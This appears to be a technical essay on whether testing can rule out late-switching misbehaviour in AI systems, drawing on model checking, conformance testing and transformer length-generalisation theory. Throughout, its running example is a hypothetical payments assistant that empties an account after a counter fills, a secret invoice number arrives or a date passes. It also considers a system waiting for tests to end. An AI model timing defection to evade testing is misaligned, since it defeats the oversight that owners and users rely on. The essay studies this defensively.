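The rule of three is also harder to apply to long tasks. To show that a model fails on at most one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent runs with no failures. If each run is a task that would take a skilled person a month, somebody has to check the equivalent of 250 years of skilled work for faults, and the tests still would not cover a task that takes two months.

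## Bounded memory and size

A limit on size makes a class of systems finite, since for any $c$ there are fewer than $2^{c+1}$ programs of at most $c$ bits. Every finite class has a sufficient horizon, which is the latest time at which any of its bad members first fails. Whether a firm can find an upper bound on that horizon, and run tests that long, depends mostly on how much memory the programs may use.

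### Short programs with unlimited memory

Let $H(c)$ be the smallest sufficient horizon for programs of at most $c$ bits. If the programs may use unlimited memory, no method can compute $H(c)$ for every $c$. The proof adapts Pérez-Acle's program that misbehaves only if another computation halts. For any program $P$ that needs no input, we can build an assistant that runs one step of $P$ after properly handling each invoice. Once $P$ has halted, the assistant empties the account at the next invoice. If $P$ halts after $t$ steps, the assistant first fails at invoice $t+1$.

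The assistant's program is longer than $P$ by a fixed number of bits, so its length $c$ is easy to compute. If someone could also compute $H(c)$, or any upper bound on it, they could run $P$ for that many steps. If $P$ hadn't halted by then, it never would, because a later halt would make the assistant fail for the first time after a sufficient horizon. This would solve the halting problem, so no computable formula gives even an upper bound on $H(c)$ for every $c$.

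It may still be possible to find the horizon for a small class of programs, such as the Turing machines with a given number of states. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a small table of rules and has an endless tape as its memory. Its "states" are the entries in the table, so even a machine with few states has unlimited memory. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver number $S(n)$ as the largest number of steps that a machine with $n$ states and two tape symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. Any such machine still running after $S(n)$ steps will run forever, so $S(n)$ is a sufficient horizon for showing that it never halts.

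The first four values of $S(n)$ are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. In 1989, two researchers had found a machine that runs for this many steps, but the proof that no five-state machine runs longer before halting came only in 2024. It covers 181,385,789 machines, and a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) has verified it. With six states, simulation is infeasible because $S(6)$ is larger than a tower of powers $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$ whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

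For somewhat larger machines, it can also be difficult or impossible to prove that a run is long enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe a machine with 25 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so nobody can establish $S(25)$ without settling the conjecture. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if it finds a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of $S(748)$ or any upper bound on it, because running the machine up to that bound would complete a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible. The machine's table of rules would fit into about two kilobytes. So for programs of this size with unlimited memory, a sufficient horizon exists, but the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove that any particular number is large enough.

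A horizon that is long enough for one claim may also be far too short for another. Running a five-state machine for $S(5)$ steps, about 47 million, is enough to tell whether it will ever halt, but may not be enough to tell whether its behaviour will ever become repetitive. One such machine runs irregularly for more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps before entering an infinite loop. Researchers found it while searching through all the small machines, and nobody had designed it to switch late.

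### A machine with finitely many states

No real computer has unlimited memory. A system with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, one for each possible content of its memory. Because the number of states is finite, a bound is easy to compute.

Let a machine have $N$ states, and suppose that some sequence of inputs takes it to a bad state, one in which it does something unacceptable. Let $L$ be the length of the shortest such sequence. The machine passes through $L+1$ states along the way, counting the starting state and any repeats. If $L$ were $N$ or more, it would have to visit some state twice. Removing the inputs between the two visits would still leave a sequence that leads to the bad state, because what the machine does after a visit depends only on the state and the inputs that follow. But that sequence would be shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. So $L$ is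 at most $N-1$, and checking every input sequence of up to $N-1$ symbols is enough to find out whether the machine can reach a bad state.

This proof assumes that the machine's state is enough to tell whether its action is acceptable. That assumption can fail for a rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice", since the assistant's state may not record what it has paid. The tester can fix this by adding a monitor, a second machine that tracks whatever the rule depends on. If the monitor has $M$ states, the two machines together have at most $NM$ states, and the bound becomes $NM-1$. The monitor can easily be the larger of the two. If there are 1,000 possible invoices, it needs $2^{1000}$ states to track which ones the assistant has already paid.

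### Searching a known design

Engineers use such bounds when checking circuit designs. In bounded model checking, they start from a complete description of a system's states and the possible steps between them. Software turns the question "Can this system break the rule within $k$ steps?" into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. If the answer is no, they increase $k$ and ask again.

In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues study when engineers can stop checking. They define a completeness threshold as a number $k$ such that a system with no violation of length $k$ or less has no violation at all. The smallest threshold for a given system and rule is the length of the shortest violation, or zero if there is none, so finding it is at least as hard as determining whether the system can violate the rule. They therefore use how the system's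 states connect to compute a larger number that is still a valid threshold.

For the rule that the system never reaches a bad state, Clarke and colleagues use the number of steps needed to reach the state farthest from the starting state, taking the shortest route. For a system with $N$ states, this is never more than $N-1$ and may be much less. A device that stores the last 1,024 bytes it received has $2^{8192}$ states, but 1,024 one-byte inputs are enough to put it into any of them. Clarke and colleagues also cite a study of hardware in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20, where the diameter is the greatest such distance between any two reachable states.

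Finite memory also helps with liveness claims, which no finite test can refute without an assumption like this. Suppose an assistant should eventually hand back control, and let $r$ be the length of the longest path through its states that never repeats a state. If it has kept control for more than $r$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state. Repeating the inputs from that loop could keep it there forever, so the claim is false. For this kind of claim, $r$ plays the same role as the greatest distance from the starting state does for safety claims.

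These thresholds can grow exponentially with the number of bits of memory. In hardware, the main cause of very long paths without repetition is counters. Since the solver's work can in turn grow exponentially with the length of the path, Clarke and colleagues arrive at a worst case that is doubly exponential in the number of bits. A method that keeps a list of the states it has already visited avoids one of the two exponentials, but the list itself may become too long to store. In practice, they say, engineers normally use bounded model checking to find bugs and not to prove that there are none. (To prove that, they can instead look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, which makes the length of the run irrelevant.)

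### Combination locks

A black-box tester has no description of the machine's states, and even if she knows how many there are, she may have to try an enormous number of input sequences. *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (Moore, 1956) introduced the standard example, a machine that works like a combination lock. Each correct input moves it one state forward, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. If the machine has $n$ states and accepts $d$ different inputs, opening it takes $n-1$ correct inputs in a row, and the tester may have to try all $d^{\,n-1}$ combinations. With seven states and ten digits, the combination is only six digits long, but there are a million possibilities.

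The assistant that pays any invoice bearing one secret twelve-digit number contains a lock of this kind. If it reads the number digit by digit, it needs only 14 states to recognise the secret: one for each count of correct digits so far, from zero to twelve, and one for having seen a wrong digit. The $N-1$ bound for this component is 13 inputs, but this does not help a tester who would have to try a trillion numbers.

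### Testing against a specification

Besides the number of states, testers often have a specification, a machine that gives the right output for every input. They want to know whether the black box matches it on all inputs. With the specification alone, no finite set of tests can establish this, for the same reason that no fixed horizon rules out every $D_n$. The computer scientist Peleska calls this the "time-bomb problem" in a tutorial on testing. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently showed that a finite set is enough if the black box has at most $k$ more states than the specification.

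Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, explain the method with a machine that reads words made of the letters $a$ and $b$ and accepts a word if its last letter but one is $a$. The machine has four states. The tester needs two sets of words:

- $C$ contains a word that leads to each state. Here it consists of the empty word, $a$, $aa$ and $ab$.
- $W$ contains enough words to tell any two states apart. Here it consists of the empty word and $a$.

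Each test is a word from $C$, followed by any string of up to $k+1$ letters, followed by a word from $W$. If the tester assumes no extra states, this gives 14 different tests, none longer than four letters. Any machine with at most four states that gives the right answer on these 14 words gives the right answer on every word, however long.

To see why this works, suppose the black box has passed the tests. The words in $C$ have then led it to four states that must be different, because they respond differently to the words in $W$. If it has states the tester hasn't reached, at least one is one letter away from a state she has reached. Adding one letter at a time, she reaches all $k$ extra states after at most $k$ letters. With one more letter, she tries every step out of every state, and the words in $W$ then show where each step leads.

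In this example, the number of tests for $k$ extra states is $15 \times 2^k - 1$. That is 15,359 tests for ten extra states and about 16 trillion for forty, although no test is longer than 44 letters. Forty extra states correspond to less than four more bits of memory. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the black box and explains that the exponential growth is unavoidable. In *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis illustrates the reason with a black box whose extra states form a combination lock attached to an otherwise correct machine.

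The tester must also choose $k$. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, object that there is usually no sensible way to limit it to a small number, because one additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. They propose a different assumption, roughly that any state of the black box can be reached by a familiar sequence of inputs followed by at most $k$ arbitrary ones. They prove that two widely used kinds of test set, designed for at most $k$ extra states, also cover the much larger class of machines that satisfy this assumption. For a 55-state model of an internet server with 13 inputs, the class for $k = 2$ includes machines with up to 9,309 states.

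This is a considerable improvement for bugs close to ordinary use, but it doesn't help against late switches. The assistant that counts to 5,000 has states thousands of steps away from any short sequence, so it falls outside the class. A tester who adopts Vaandrager and Melse's assumption is assuming that there is no such counter, and she can't use her tests to check whether that is true.

A firm would also struggle to specify the one right output for every input to its payments assistant. Yannakakis describes a way around this, called black box checking. The tester uses the system's answers to build a model of it, uses software to check that the model obeys a rule such as "no payment without an order", and then tests whether the system behaves like the model. But this last step is the same kind of testing as before, and needs the same limit on the number of states.

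### Five bytes and a kilobyte

Suppose someone adds a 40-bit counter to the payments assistant. The counter goes up by one at each step, and when it is full the assistant empties the account. Filling it takes $2^{40}$ steps, or about 1.1 trillion, which is about 35 years at a thousand steps a second. Every input advances the counter, so the tester doesn't have to guess which input triggers the theft, but she has to keep the test running until the counter fills.

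The tester might be able to run the assistant a thousand times faster, and would then see the failure after 13 days. But whoever added the counter could make it longer. An 80-bit counter uses ten bytes instead of five, and would take 38 million years to fill at a billion steps a second. If the tester can find the counter in memory and change it, she can set it to one below its maximum and see what happens at the next step.

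One kilobyte of memory allows $2^{8192}$ states, or about $10^{2466}$. A machine taking a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than $10^{27}$. The $N-1$ bound is still correct for a system with one kilobyte of memory, but it is useless as a test plan. An assistant in actual use has access to far more memory, including everything it can write and later read back, such as files and entries in the firm's database.

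The firm could instead restrict the assistant's memory until a feasible test is sufficient. For the $N-1$ bound to justify a test of 1,000 invoices, the assistant could have at most 1,001 states, which is slightly less than ten bits. That is too little to store the last invoice's twelve-digit number, which takes 40 bits, the same as the counter that runs for 35 years. So any assistant with enough memory to be useful for this job also has enough to wait longer than anyone will test it. A memory limit alone can't rule out the late switch, and the firm would need some reason to believe that the assistant doesn't use its memory to count. For transformers, such a reason might come from how the architecture processes long inputs.

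### The small scope hypothesis

Engineers who cannot reach the threshold often search up to a smaller bound. They rely on the small scope hypothesis, the idea that most bugs show up in some small example. If a program for sorting lists is wrong, it probably sorts some list of three or four items wrongly, so trying every short list will expose most mistakes. Researchers have tested the hypothesis by planting small errors in correct programs, running the programs on every input up to a certain size, and counting how many of the errors they detect.

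Even some accidental bugs appear only when a program reaches a limit. A buffer that holds 10,000 items may fail only when it is full, and a 32-bit counter of milliseconds reaches its maximum after almost 50 days. An engineer can lower such a limit for the test, for instance by shrinking the buffer to ten items, but only if she knows the limit exists and can change it.

The hypothesis is that most accidental bugs have small examples, which allows for any number of exceptions. Once the developers have fixed every fault they found in small examples, the faults that remain are the exceptions. Yannakakis describes testing as a game in which the other player decides what is in the black box and may help the tester, oppose her, or choose at random. A record of accidental bugs is evidence about something like random choice. An attacker who knows that the firm tests up to 1,000 invoices will choose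 a fault that first appears at 1,001 or later, and so will a system that is waiting for the tests to end.

Language models also have too many short prompts for anyone to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

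## Input-length bounds for transformers

Language models can fail on inputs longer than their training examples without anyone intending it. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalisation, and some have asked how long the examples must be to guarantee that a transformer that gets them all right will also get every longer input right. A tester who knew that length could use it as a sufficient test horizon.

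### The length that tells any two systems apart

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) defines the length complexity of a class of systems that read a string of letters and answer yes or no. It is the smallest $n$ for which any two different members of the class disagree on some string of at most $n$ letters. Let $N(c)$ be the length complexity of the class of such systems with descriptions of size at most $c$. If a tester's specification and the system she is testing both belong to this class and agree on every string of up to $N(c)$ letters, they agree on every string.

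For two finite automata (machines with finitely many states) with at most $c$ states each, testing all strings of up to $2c-2$ letters is enough to reveal any difference in their answers. The tester can list the states of both machines together, at most $2c$ in all, and group them by the answers they lead to. If she looks only at the answer each state gives immediately, there are at most two groups. Each time she allows one more letter, either at least one group splits or the groups will never split again, however long the strings get. Two groups can grow to at most $2c$, so there are at most $2c-2$ splits. For two machines with ten states each, she needs only strings of up to 18 letters.

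Only finitely many systems have a description of size at most $c$, so $N(c)$ is finite. But there may be no way to compute it, as with short programs that may use unlimited memory. Chen, Ma and Li prove that a computable upper bound on $N(c)$ exists exactly when equivalence is decidable, meaning that some method can always determine whether two descriptions specify the same system. The theorem assumes that every system answers every string in finite time.

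A computable bound lets us decide whether two descriptions of size at most $c$ specify the same system. We run both systems on every string no longer than the bound, and if they never disagree, they are the same. Conversely, a method for deciding equivalence lets us compute $N(c)$. We list all descriptions of size at most $c$ and use the method to find every pair that specifies different systems. For each such pair, we try longer and longer strings until the two systems disagree, which they must eventually do. The greatest length needed for any pair is $N(c)$.

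Context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as brackets in computer code, show that $N(c)$ can be uncomputable even when each test is quick. A standard algorithm decides whether a grammar allows a given string in time that grows with the cube of the string's length. But no algorithm can decide whether two grammars allow the same strings, so $N(c)$ has no computable bound. A learner that sees all strings up to a steadily increasing length will still eventually settle on a correct grammar, but it can't tell when it has done so.

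### Whether a system ever defects

To check whether an assistant ever defects, a tester can try to combine it with a rule for judging its replies to make an alarm, a system that accepts (answers yes to) exactly those inputs to which the assistant replies unacceptably. The assistant never defects if and only if the alarm accepts nothing. Deciding whether the set of accepted inputs is empty is known as the emptiness problem.

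If the tester could compute a bound on the length of the shortest accepted string, she could solve the emptiness problem by running the alarm on every string up to that bound. She can also turn the question of whether two systems accept the same strings into an emptiness problem by building a third system that accepts a string when exactly one of the two does. In a class that allows such combinations, a computable length bound therefore exists exactly when the emptiness problem is decidable.

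Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, anyone trying to solve the emptiness problem is allowed to read the system's full description. A proof that the problem is undecidable therefore limits white-box checks as well as black-box ones.

### A language that counts

Yang and colleagues study this problem for C-RASP, a small programming language that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition. It can add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The program's output for the whole string is the value it computes at the last position.

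Suppose a string records each of a firm's approved orders as $o$ and each payment as $p$. A C-RASP program can detect whether payments ever outnumbered orders. At each position, it checks whether the count of $p$ so far exceeds the count of $o$. It then counts the positions where this was true and accepts if there was at least one. This program has depth two because it counts the results of an earlier count.

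A transformer can do something similar because its attention takes weighted averages over earlier positions. With equal weights, the average gives the proportion of positions that meet a condition, and comparing proportions amounts to comparing counts. C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as one idealised kind of transformer, and a program's depth corresponds to the transformer's number of layers. These transformers round values to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, where precision grows with input length.

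*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had already connected C-RASP to learning. It considered an idealized learner that fits a transformer to all strings up to some length while keeping a measure of the transformer's complexity low. For tasks that C-RASP can express, this learner gets strings of up to twice that length right once the training strings are long enough, but the paper gave no number for how long they must be. In experiments, the theory predicted fairly well which tasks real transformers would handle on longer inputs.

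Chen, Ma and Li found length bounds for some one-layer and two-layer programs. For a restricted kind of one-layer program whose constants are at most $T$, strings of length proportional to $T^2$ are enough. They left open whether C-RASP as a whole has such a bound, and Yang and colleagues proved that it has no computable one, even at depth two. The two results are compatible because the two-layer programs that Chen, Ma and Li considered cannot use constants in comparisons such as "payments exceed orders by at most 4".

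### Equations hidden in strings

The proof uses a problem that the mathematician David Hilbert posed in 1900, which was to find a method that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equation has a solution.

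The first step is to break the equation into small equations of the form $x = c$, $x + y = z$ or $x \cdot y = z$. Each variable has its own letter, and the number of times that letter occurs in the string represents the variable's value. Addition is then easy, since the program only has to check that the counts for $x$ and $y$ add up to the count for $z$.

C-RASP cannot multiply two counts, so the string has to set out the multiplication in a form that the program can check. Using capitals as extra marker letters, a string for $2 \cdot 3 = 6$ is

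$$xx\;\;zzyZZY\;\;zzyZZY\;\;zzyZZY.$$

The string contains two $x$s, three $y$s and six $z$s. The program first checks that the letters come in the right order. At every $y$, it checks that the count of $z$ minus the count of $Z$ equals the count of $x$, so each block of $z$s must be as long as the block of $x$s. At every $Y$, it checks that the counts of $z$ and $Z$ are equal again. The number of $z$s therefore equals the number of $x$s times the number of $y$s.

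The full string contains one such section for each step, with a separator between sections. The program also checks that each variable has the same value in every section where it appears. A method that could decide whether such a program accepts at least one string would solve Hilbert's problem.

Even an equation with small coefficients can require an enormous string. The smallest whole-number solution of $x^2 = 61y^2 + 1$ with $y \ge 1$ has $x = 1{,}766{,}319{,}049$. A string that encodes this solution must contain one letter $x^2$ times, which is more than $3 \times 10^{18}$. At a million letters a second, reading that letter alone would take almost 100,000 years. An assistant that defected only on such strings would pass every feasible test, although its program contains no constant above 61. Mathematicians can solve this equation, but no method works for every polynomial equation in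 whole numbers. Any computable formula that sets the test horizon from the program's size will give too short a horizon for some C-RASP program.

### Rounding restores a bound

Real computers also round numbers inside attention, which makes a transformer less powerful. Suppose attention weights keep ten binary places and the computer rounds down. To average over 2,000 positions, the transformer would have to give each a weight of 1/2,000, which becomes zero because it is below 1/1,024. The transformer can no longer compare two counts that grow without limit, though it can still check whether something has happened at least a certain number of times.

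Yang and colleagues show that such fixed-precision transformers accept the same sets of strings as C-RASP programs that never subtract. These programs have a computable length bound that is exponential in the size of the program. The proof rewrites a condition such as "at least 1,000 payments" as "a payment, before it another payment, before that another", and so on up to 1,000. The number 1,000 has only ten binary digits, so the rewritten condition can be exponentially longer than the original, but it refers only to events at earlier positions. By a known theorem, if any string meets such a condition, so does one whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the condition.

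In the worst case, the bound cannot be made much smaller. The program "the count of $a$ is exactly 1,000,000,000" needs only 30 binary digits for its constant, but the shortest string it accepts has a billion letters. The five-byte counter in the payments assistant is similar, except that the transformer receives the whole string at once and does not have to remember anything between inputs. For transformers, the bound is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, the number of layers and the dimension (how many numbers represent each token). The dimension alone is in the thousands for a large language model, so the bound is too large to use as a test plan.

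### How hard it is to search for an accepted input

Even with a length bound, someone must still check whether any input within it triggers the fault. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard this is for encoders, transformers that read a whole text and give one verdict, as a spam filter does. They show that many verification questions take this form. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a permitted value, one asks whether it accepts any text that breaks the rule.

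| Encoder and inputs | Does it accept any input? |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, any length | Undecidable |
| Precision growing with the logarithm of the length, any length | Undecidable |
| Fixed precision, any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |
| Exact arithmetic, at most $n$ letters, $n$ in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Exact arithmetic, at most $n$ letters, $n$ in unary | NP-complete |

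A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in time polynomial in the length of the question, and in NEXPTIME if it can do so in exponential time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class. No polynomial-time method can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem in every case. Most computer scientists believe the same is true of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

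The last two rows of the table describe the same search, with the length bound written in unary in one and in binary in the other. A bound of 1,000 takes a thousand strokes in unary and ten digits in binary. A computer can check a proposed input of 1,000 letters in time polynomial in 1,000. That time is also polynomial in the length of the question if the tester writes the bound in unary, but exponential if she writes it in binary. So a short instruction such as "check all inputs up to a million tokens" can require far more work than its length suggests.

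Sälzer and colleagues use a puzzle about tiling a floor for the undecidable cases. The input lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder accepts only if all neighbouring tiles match and the first and last tiles are the right ones. No method can decide, for every set of tiles, whether such a floor exists. For fixed precision, they show that if the encoder's information about position repeats regularly, part of any sufficiently long accepted text can be cut and the encoder will still accept the rest. So if the encoder accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length.

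The undecidability and hardness proofs rely on attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. Language models use softmax, a smoother version, and Sälzer and colleagues do not know whether the results carry over to it. The results also do not rule out methods that verify some encoders and give up on others.

### Long, repetitive test strings

A tester doesn't need to try every string up to the length bound. A long string can have a short description if it repeats itself, such as "$a$ a billion times, then $b$". In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that any two different C-RASP programs without subtraction disagree on some string whose description is only polynomially long in the size of the programs. The same holds for programs of depth one, even with subtraction.

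The proof translates a program into a machine with counters and takes any run in which the machine accepts. It then removes all the loops from the run, which makes the run short but leaves the counters at the wrong values. To correct the counters, it puts back a few of the loops, each repeated often enough. The resulting string consists of a few pieces, some repeated a great many times.

This reduces the number of strings that is certain to be enough from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program, but it doesn't shorten the strings themselves. A tester can write "$a$ a billion times" in a few characters, but the system still has to read a billion letters. The reduction also doesn't help much with a rare trigger, because the secret invoice number in the payments assistant takes twelve digits to describe, as does every other number among the trillion candidates.

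Zetzsche and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a program without subtraction accepts at least one string is NP-complete. This is consistent with the higher complexity proved for fixed-precision encoders, partly because the known translation from these encoders into C-RASP can make the program exponentially longer.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, instead consider random strings and ask whether a tester should use more of them or longer ones. Their fixed-precision transformers have no information about position except that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. To compare two transformers, they build an automaton that reads a string and records whether the two have disagreed so far. The automaton can never return to a state it has left. If it can change state at most $C$ times, two transformers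 that agree on every string of up to $C$ letters agree on every string.

If the tester draws letters at random from an alphabet of $s$ letters, each letter has at least a $1/s$ chance of moving the automaton out of any state it can leave, because at least one letter does so. If the automaton needs $C$ moves to reach a disagreement, a random string of exactly $C$ letters may reach it with probability only $s^{-C}$. With two letters and $C = 20$, that is about one string in a million, but a random string of 40 letters reaches the disagreement more than half the time. Doubling the length can therefore cut the number of strings needed by a factor of about half a million.

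In general, let $a_C(K)$ be the probability of at least $C$ moves in $K$ letters if each letter causes a move with probability $1/s$. If a learned transformer agrees with the correct one on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ letters, then with high confidence the proportion of longer strings on which they disagree is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)},$$

where $B$ depends on the sizes of the two transformers and on the level of confidence. If $K$ is less than $C$, then $a_C(K)$ is zero and the formula gives no bound, however large $N$ is. Once $K$ is well above $C$, $a_C(K)$ is close to 1, and more strings help more than longer ones.

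Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task, such as detecting whether every letter of the alphabet has appeared, and tested them on strings five times longer than those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings often worked better. This supports the general pattern, but not any particular value of $C$. One of their two formulas for $C$ includes the number of values that a single number in the model can take, raised to a power one greater than the dimension of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and a dimension of 64, that factor alone is about $10^{313}$. The other formula does not include this factor but grows very quickly with vocabulary size. Henry and colleagues say that their bounds do not yet give realistic numbers.

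The trade-off still matters for the firm with the payments assistant, which tested 10,000 runs of 1,000 invoices. With 1,000 runs of 10,000 invoices, it would have processed as many invoices and tried as many invoice numbers, and it would certainly have caught an assistant that turns bad after 5,000 invoices. But it would have had fewer independent runs, so after a clean record the rule of three would give an upper bound of three failures per 1,000 runs instead of three per 10,000, although each run would be longer. A mixture of many short runs and some very long ones would probably be sensible. However, the formula above applies to random strings, and an attacker or a system waiting for an opportunity doesn't choose its trigger at random.

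### What the theory leaves out

Most of these results assume a learner that always finds a program or transformer matching all its examples. In Chen, Ma and Li's theory, the learner is given every string up to a certain length and picks the simplest match, which would usually take far too long to compute. Yang and colleagues argue that assuming such an ideal learner makes their negative results stronger, because a real learner with less data could not have a better guarantee. For the same reason, the positive results do not carry over directly to ordinary training.

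The negative results concern the worst program in a class, and there is no evidence that training would produce a model that waits for the solution to an equation. But small transformers do fail in more ordinary ways on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. Yang and colleagues report that some models trained on strings of up to 50 letters were still right at 150, and others trained on up to 40 were still right at 500, but accuracy always fell eventually. These models were large enough to represent the correct rule, so the failures came from what they had learned.

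The theory also requires someone to write the alarm in C-RASP. "Payments never outnumber approved orders" is easy to express this way, but nobody knows how to express "this reply is acceptable". The theory does not include goals. It treats a planned defection as a set of strings on which the answer is wrong, and it covers the defection only if the trigger can appear in a string.

An assistant also writes a series of messages, rather than one answer to one text, and reads them back along with the replies. Sälzer and colleagues left out transformers with a decoder, the part that produces text one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input. Such models are so expressive that almost every question of this kind about them is easily shown to be undecidable.

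## Do stateless language models with a fixed context have a bounded horizon?

Every language model in use has a context window with a fixed maximum size, and it can take into account only the text in that window when it chooses the next token. This suggests an argument that a language model does have a sufficient test horizon.

The argument is about a single call, in which a program sends the model some text and gets a reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless by default, so a developer continuing a conversation has to resend all of it with each request. The model's weights don't change between calls, and it keeps no record of earlier ones. Suppose the input and the reply together can't exceed $L$ tokens. If the model always picks the most likely next token, its reply is a fixed function of an input of at most $L$ tokens.

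"Acceptable on every input" is then a claim about a finite set. Checking every input of up to $L$ tokens would settle it for as long as anyone used that model, because the model has no clock and no record of earlier calls. It can't count to 5,000 invoices unless the input shows how many there have been. If the invoices are numbered, for example, it can react to number 5,001, but a tester can send it that number on the first day.

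Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, put this idea in mathematical form. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. For a language model, the state is the text in the window. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$, there are roughly $T^K$ states, whatever the network's architecture.

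The researchers also trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. It has only 14 possible inputs, and they ran them all to get a table of its transition probabilities. They were not testing for safety, but the table covers everything the model can ever do.

Statelessness also makes testing easier. Anthropic's interface lets developers write the model's side of the earlier conversation, so a tester can invent a record in which the assistant has already handled 4,999 invoices and send it in one call if it fits in the context window. The model also can't remember earlier tests, which is one of the conditions for testing a strategic agent well.

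### How large the finite set is

Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a window of a million tokens for two of its models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of that size allows about

$$\left(10^5\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000{,}000}$$

inputs, a number with five million digits. Even for GPT-3, a model from 2020 with a much smaller window, Zekri and colleagues count about $10^{9632}$ combinations of a full window and a next token. Its training data contained $5 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.

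Most of these inputs are gibberish, but even the plausible ones are too numerous to check. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates their number as about $T b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next at a typical point in a text. For a million-token window, that is about $10^{1{,}000{,}004}$ plausible inputs if $b$ is 10, and more than $10^{301{,}000}$ if $b$ is only 2. Testing only plausible inputs would also miss the many possible triggers that are gibberish.

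A horizon of $L$ tokens is therefore sufficient, but nobody can check it by trying every input. The same is true of the one-step horizon of the loan classifier with a hidden backdoor. Someone might still prove the claim from the weights.

### Random replies

The argument above applies to a model that always picks the most likely token. Most applications instead sample tokens at random according to the probabilities the model computes. Softmax, the function that produces these probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. Unless rounding or a sampling rule removes the unlikely tokens, such a model could in principle write anything in any call. The strict claim that it never produces an unacceptable reply is then false, and a developer can only ask for a low probability of failure per call. Even if that probability never changes, the total risk grows with use. If each call has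 a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a billion calls is about 63%.

Zekri and colleagues prove that if a model goes on reading only its own output, it eventually settles into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on the original prompt. A tester might hope to run the model until then and stop. After $n$ steps, their bound on the remaining difference is

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K \rfloor - 1},$$

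where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in $K$ steps. The tiny model settled after about 300 steps at an ordinary temperature. But there are $T^K$ full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T^K$. For a million-token window, the bound says almost nothing until the model has produced more than $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ tokens. The long-run pattern may also include unacceptable text.

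### How the date gets in

Invoices dated 2028 already belong to the finite set of possible inputs, although no present customer would send one, so a complete check of the assistant that waits for 2028 would include them. If the assistant works out the date from the news rather than from invoices, the real newspapers of 2028 are also among the $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs, but so is every false version of them, and nobody can yet tell which are real.

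A model can receive the date without reading it as text. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds directly into the internal activations of a small language model. The model had to use this time and a written description to decide, for instance, whether stored data had expired. It chose correctly in 93% of cases. Accuracy fell to 55% when the model received no time, and to 33% when the researchers shuffled the times among the questions, because it acted on the wrong times. Accuracy was highest, at 99%, when the researchers wrote the time into the prompt.

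For a system built this way, a complete log of the text would not contain the whole input. The set of inputs is still finite, since a computer stores the time with limited precision. A tester who controls the hidden channel can also set a false time, and the results with shuffled times suggest the model would act on it.

### Outputs that come back

A model that keeps nothing between calls can still receive text that it wrote earlier. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this reingestion. A programmer might ask a model for code, and a colleague might paste that code into a new session a week later to have it improved. A model might also summarise an email or a support ticket that it drafted. Reingestion happens in every ordinary conversation through a stateless interface, because the developer sends the model's earlier replies back with each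 request, and Anthropic asks developers to return them unchanged.

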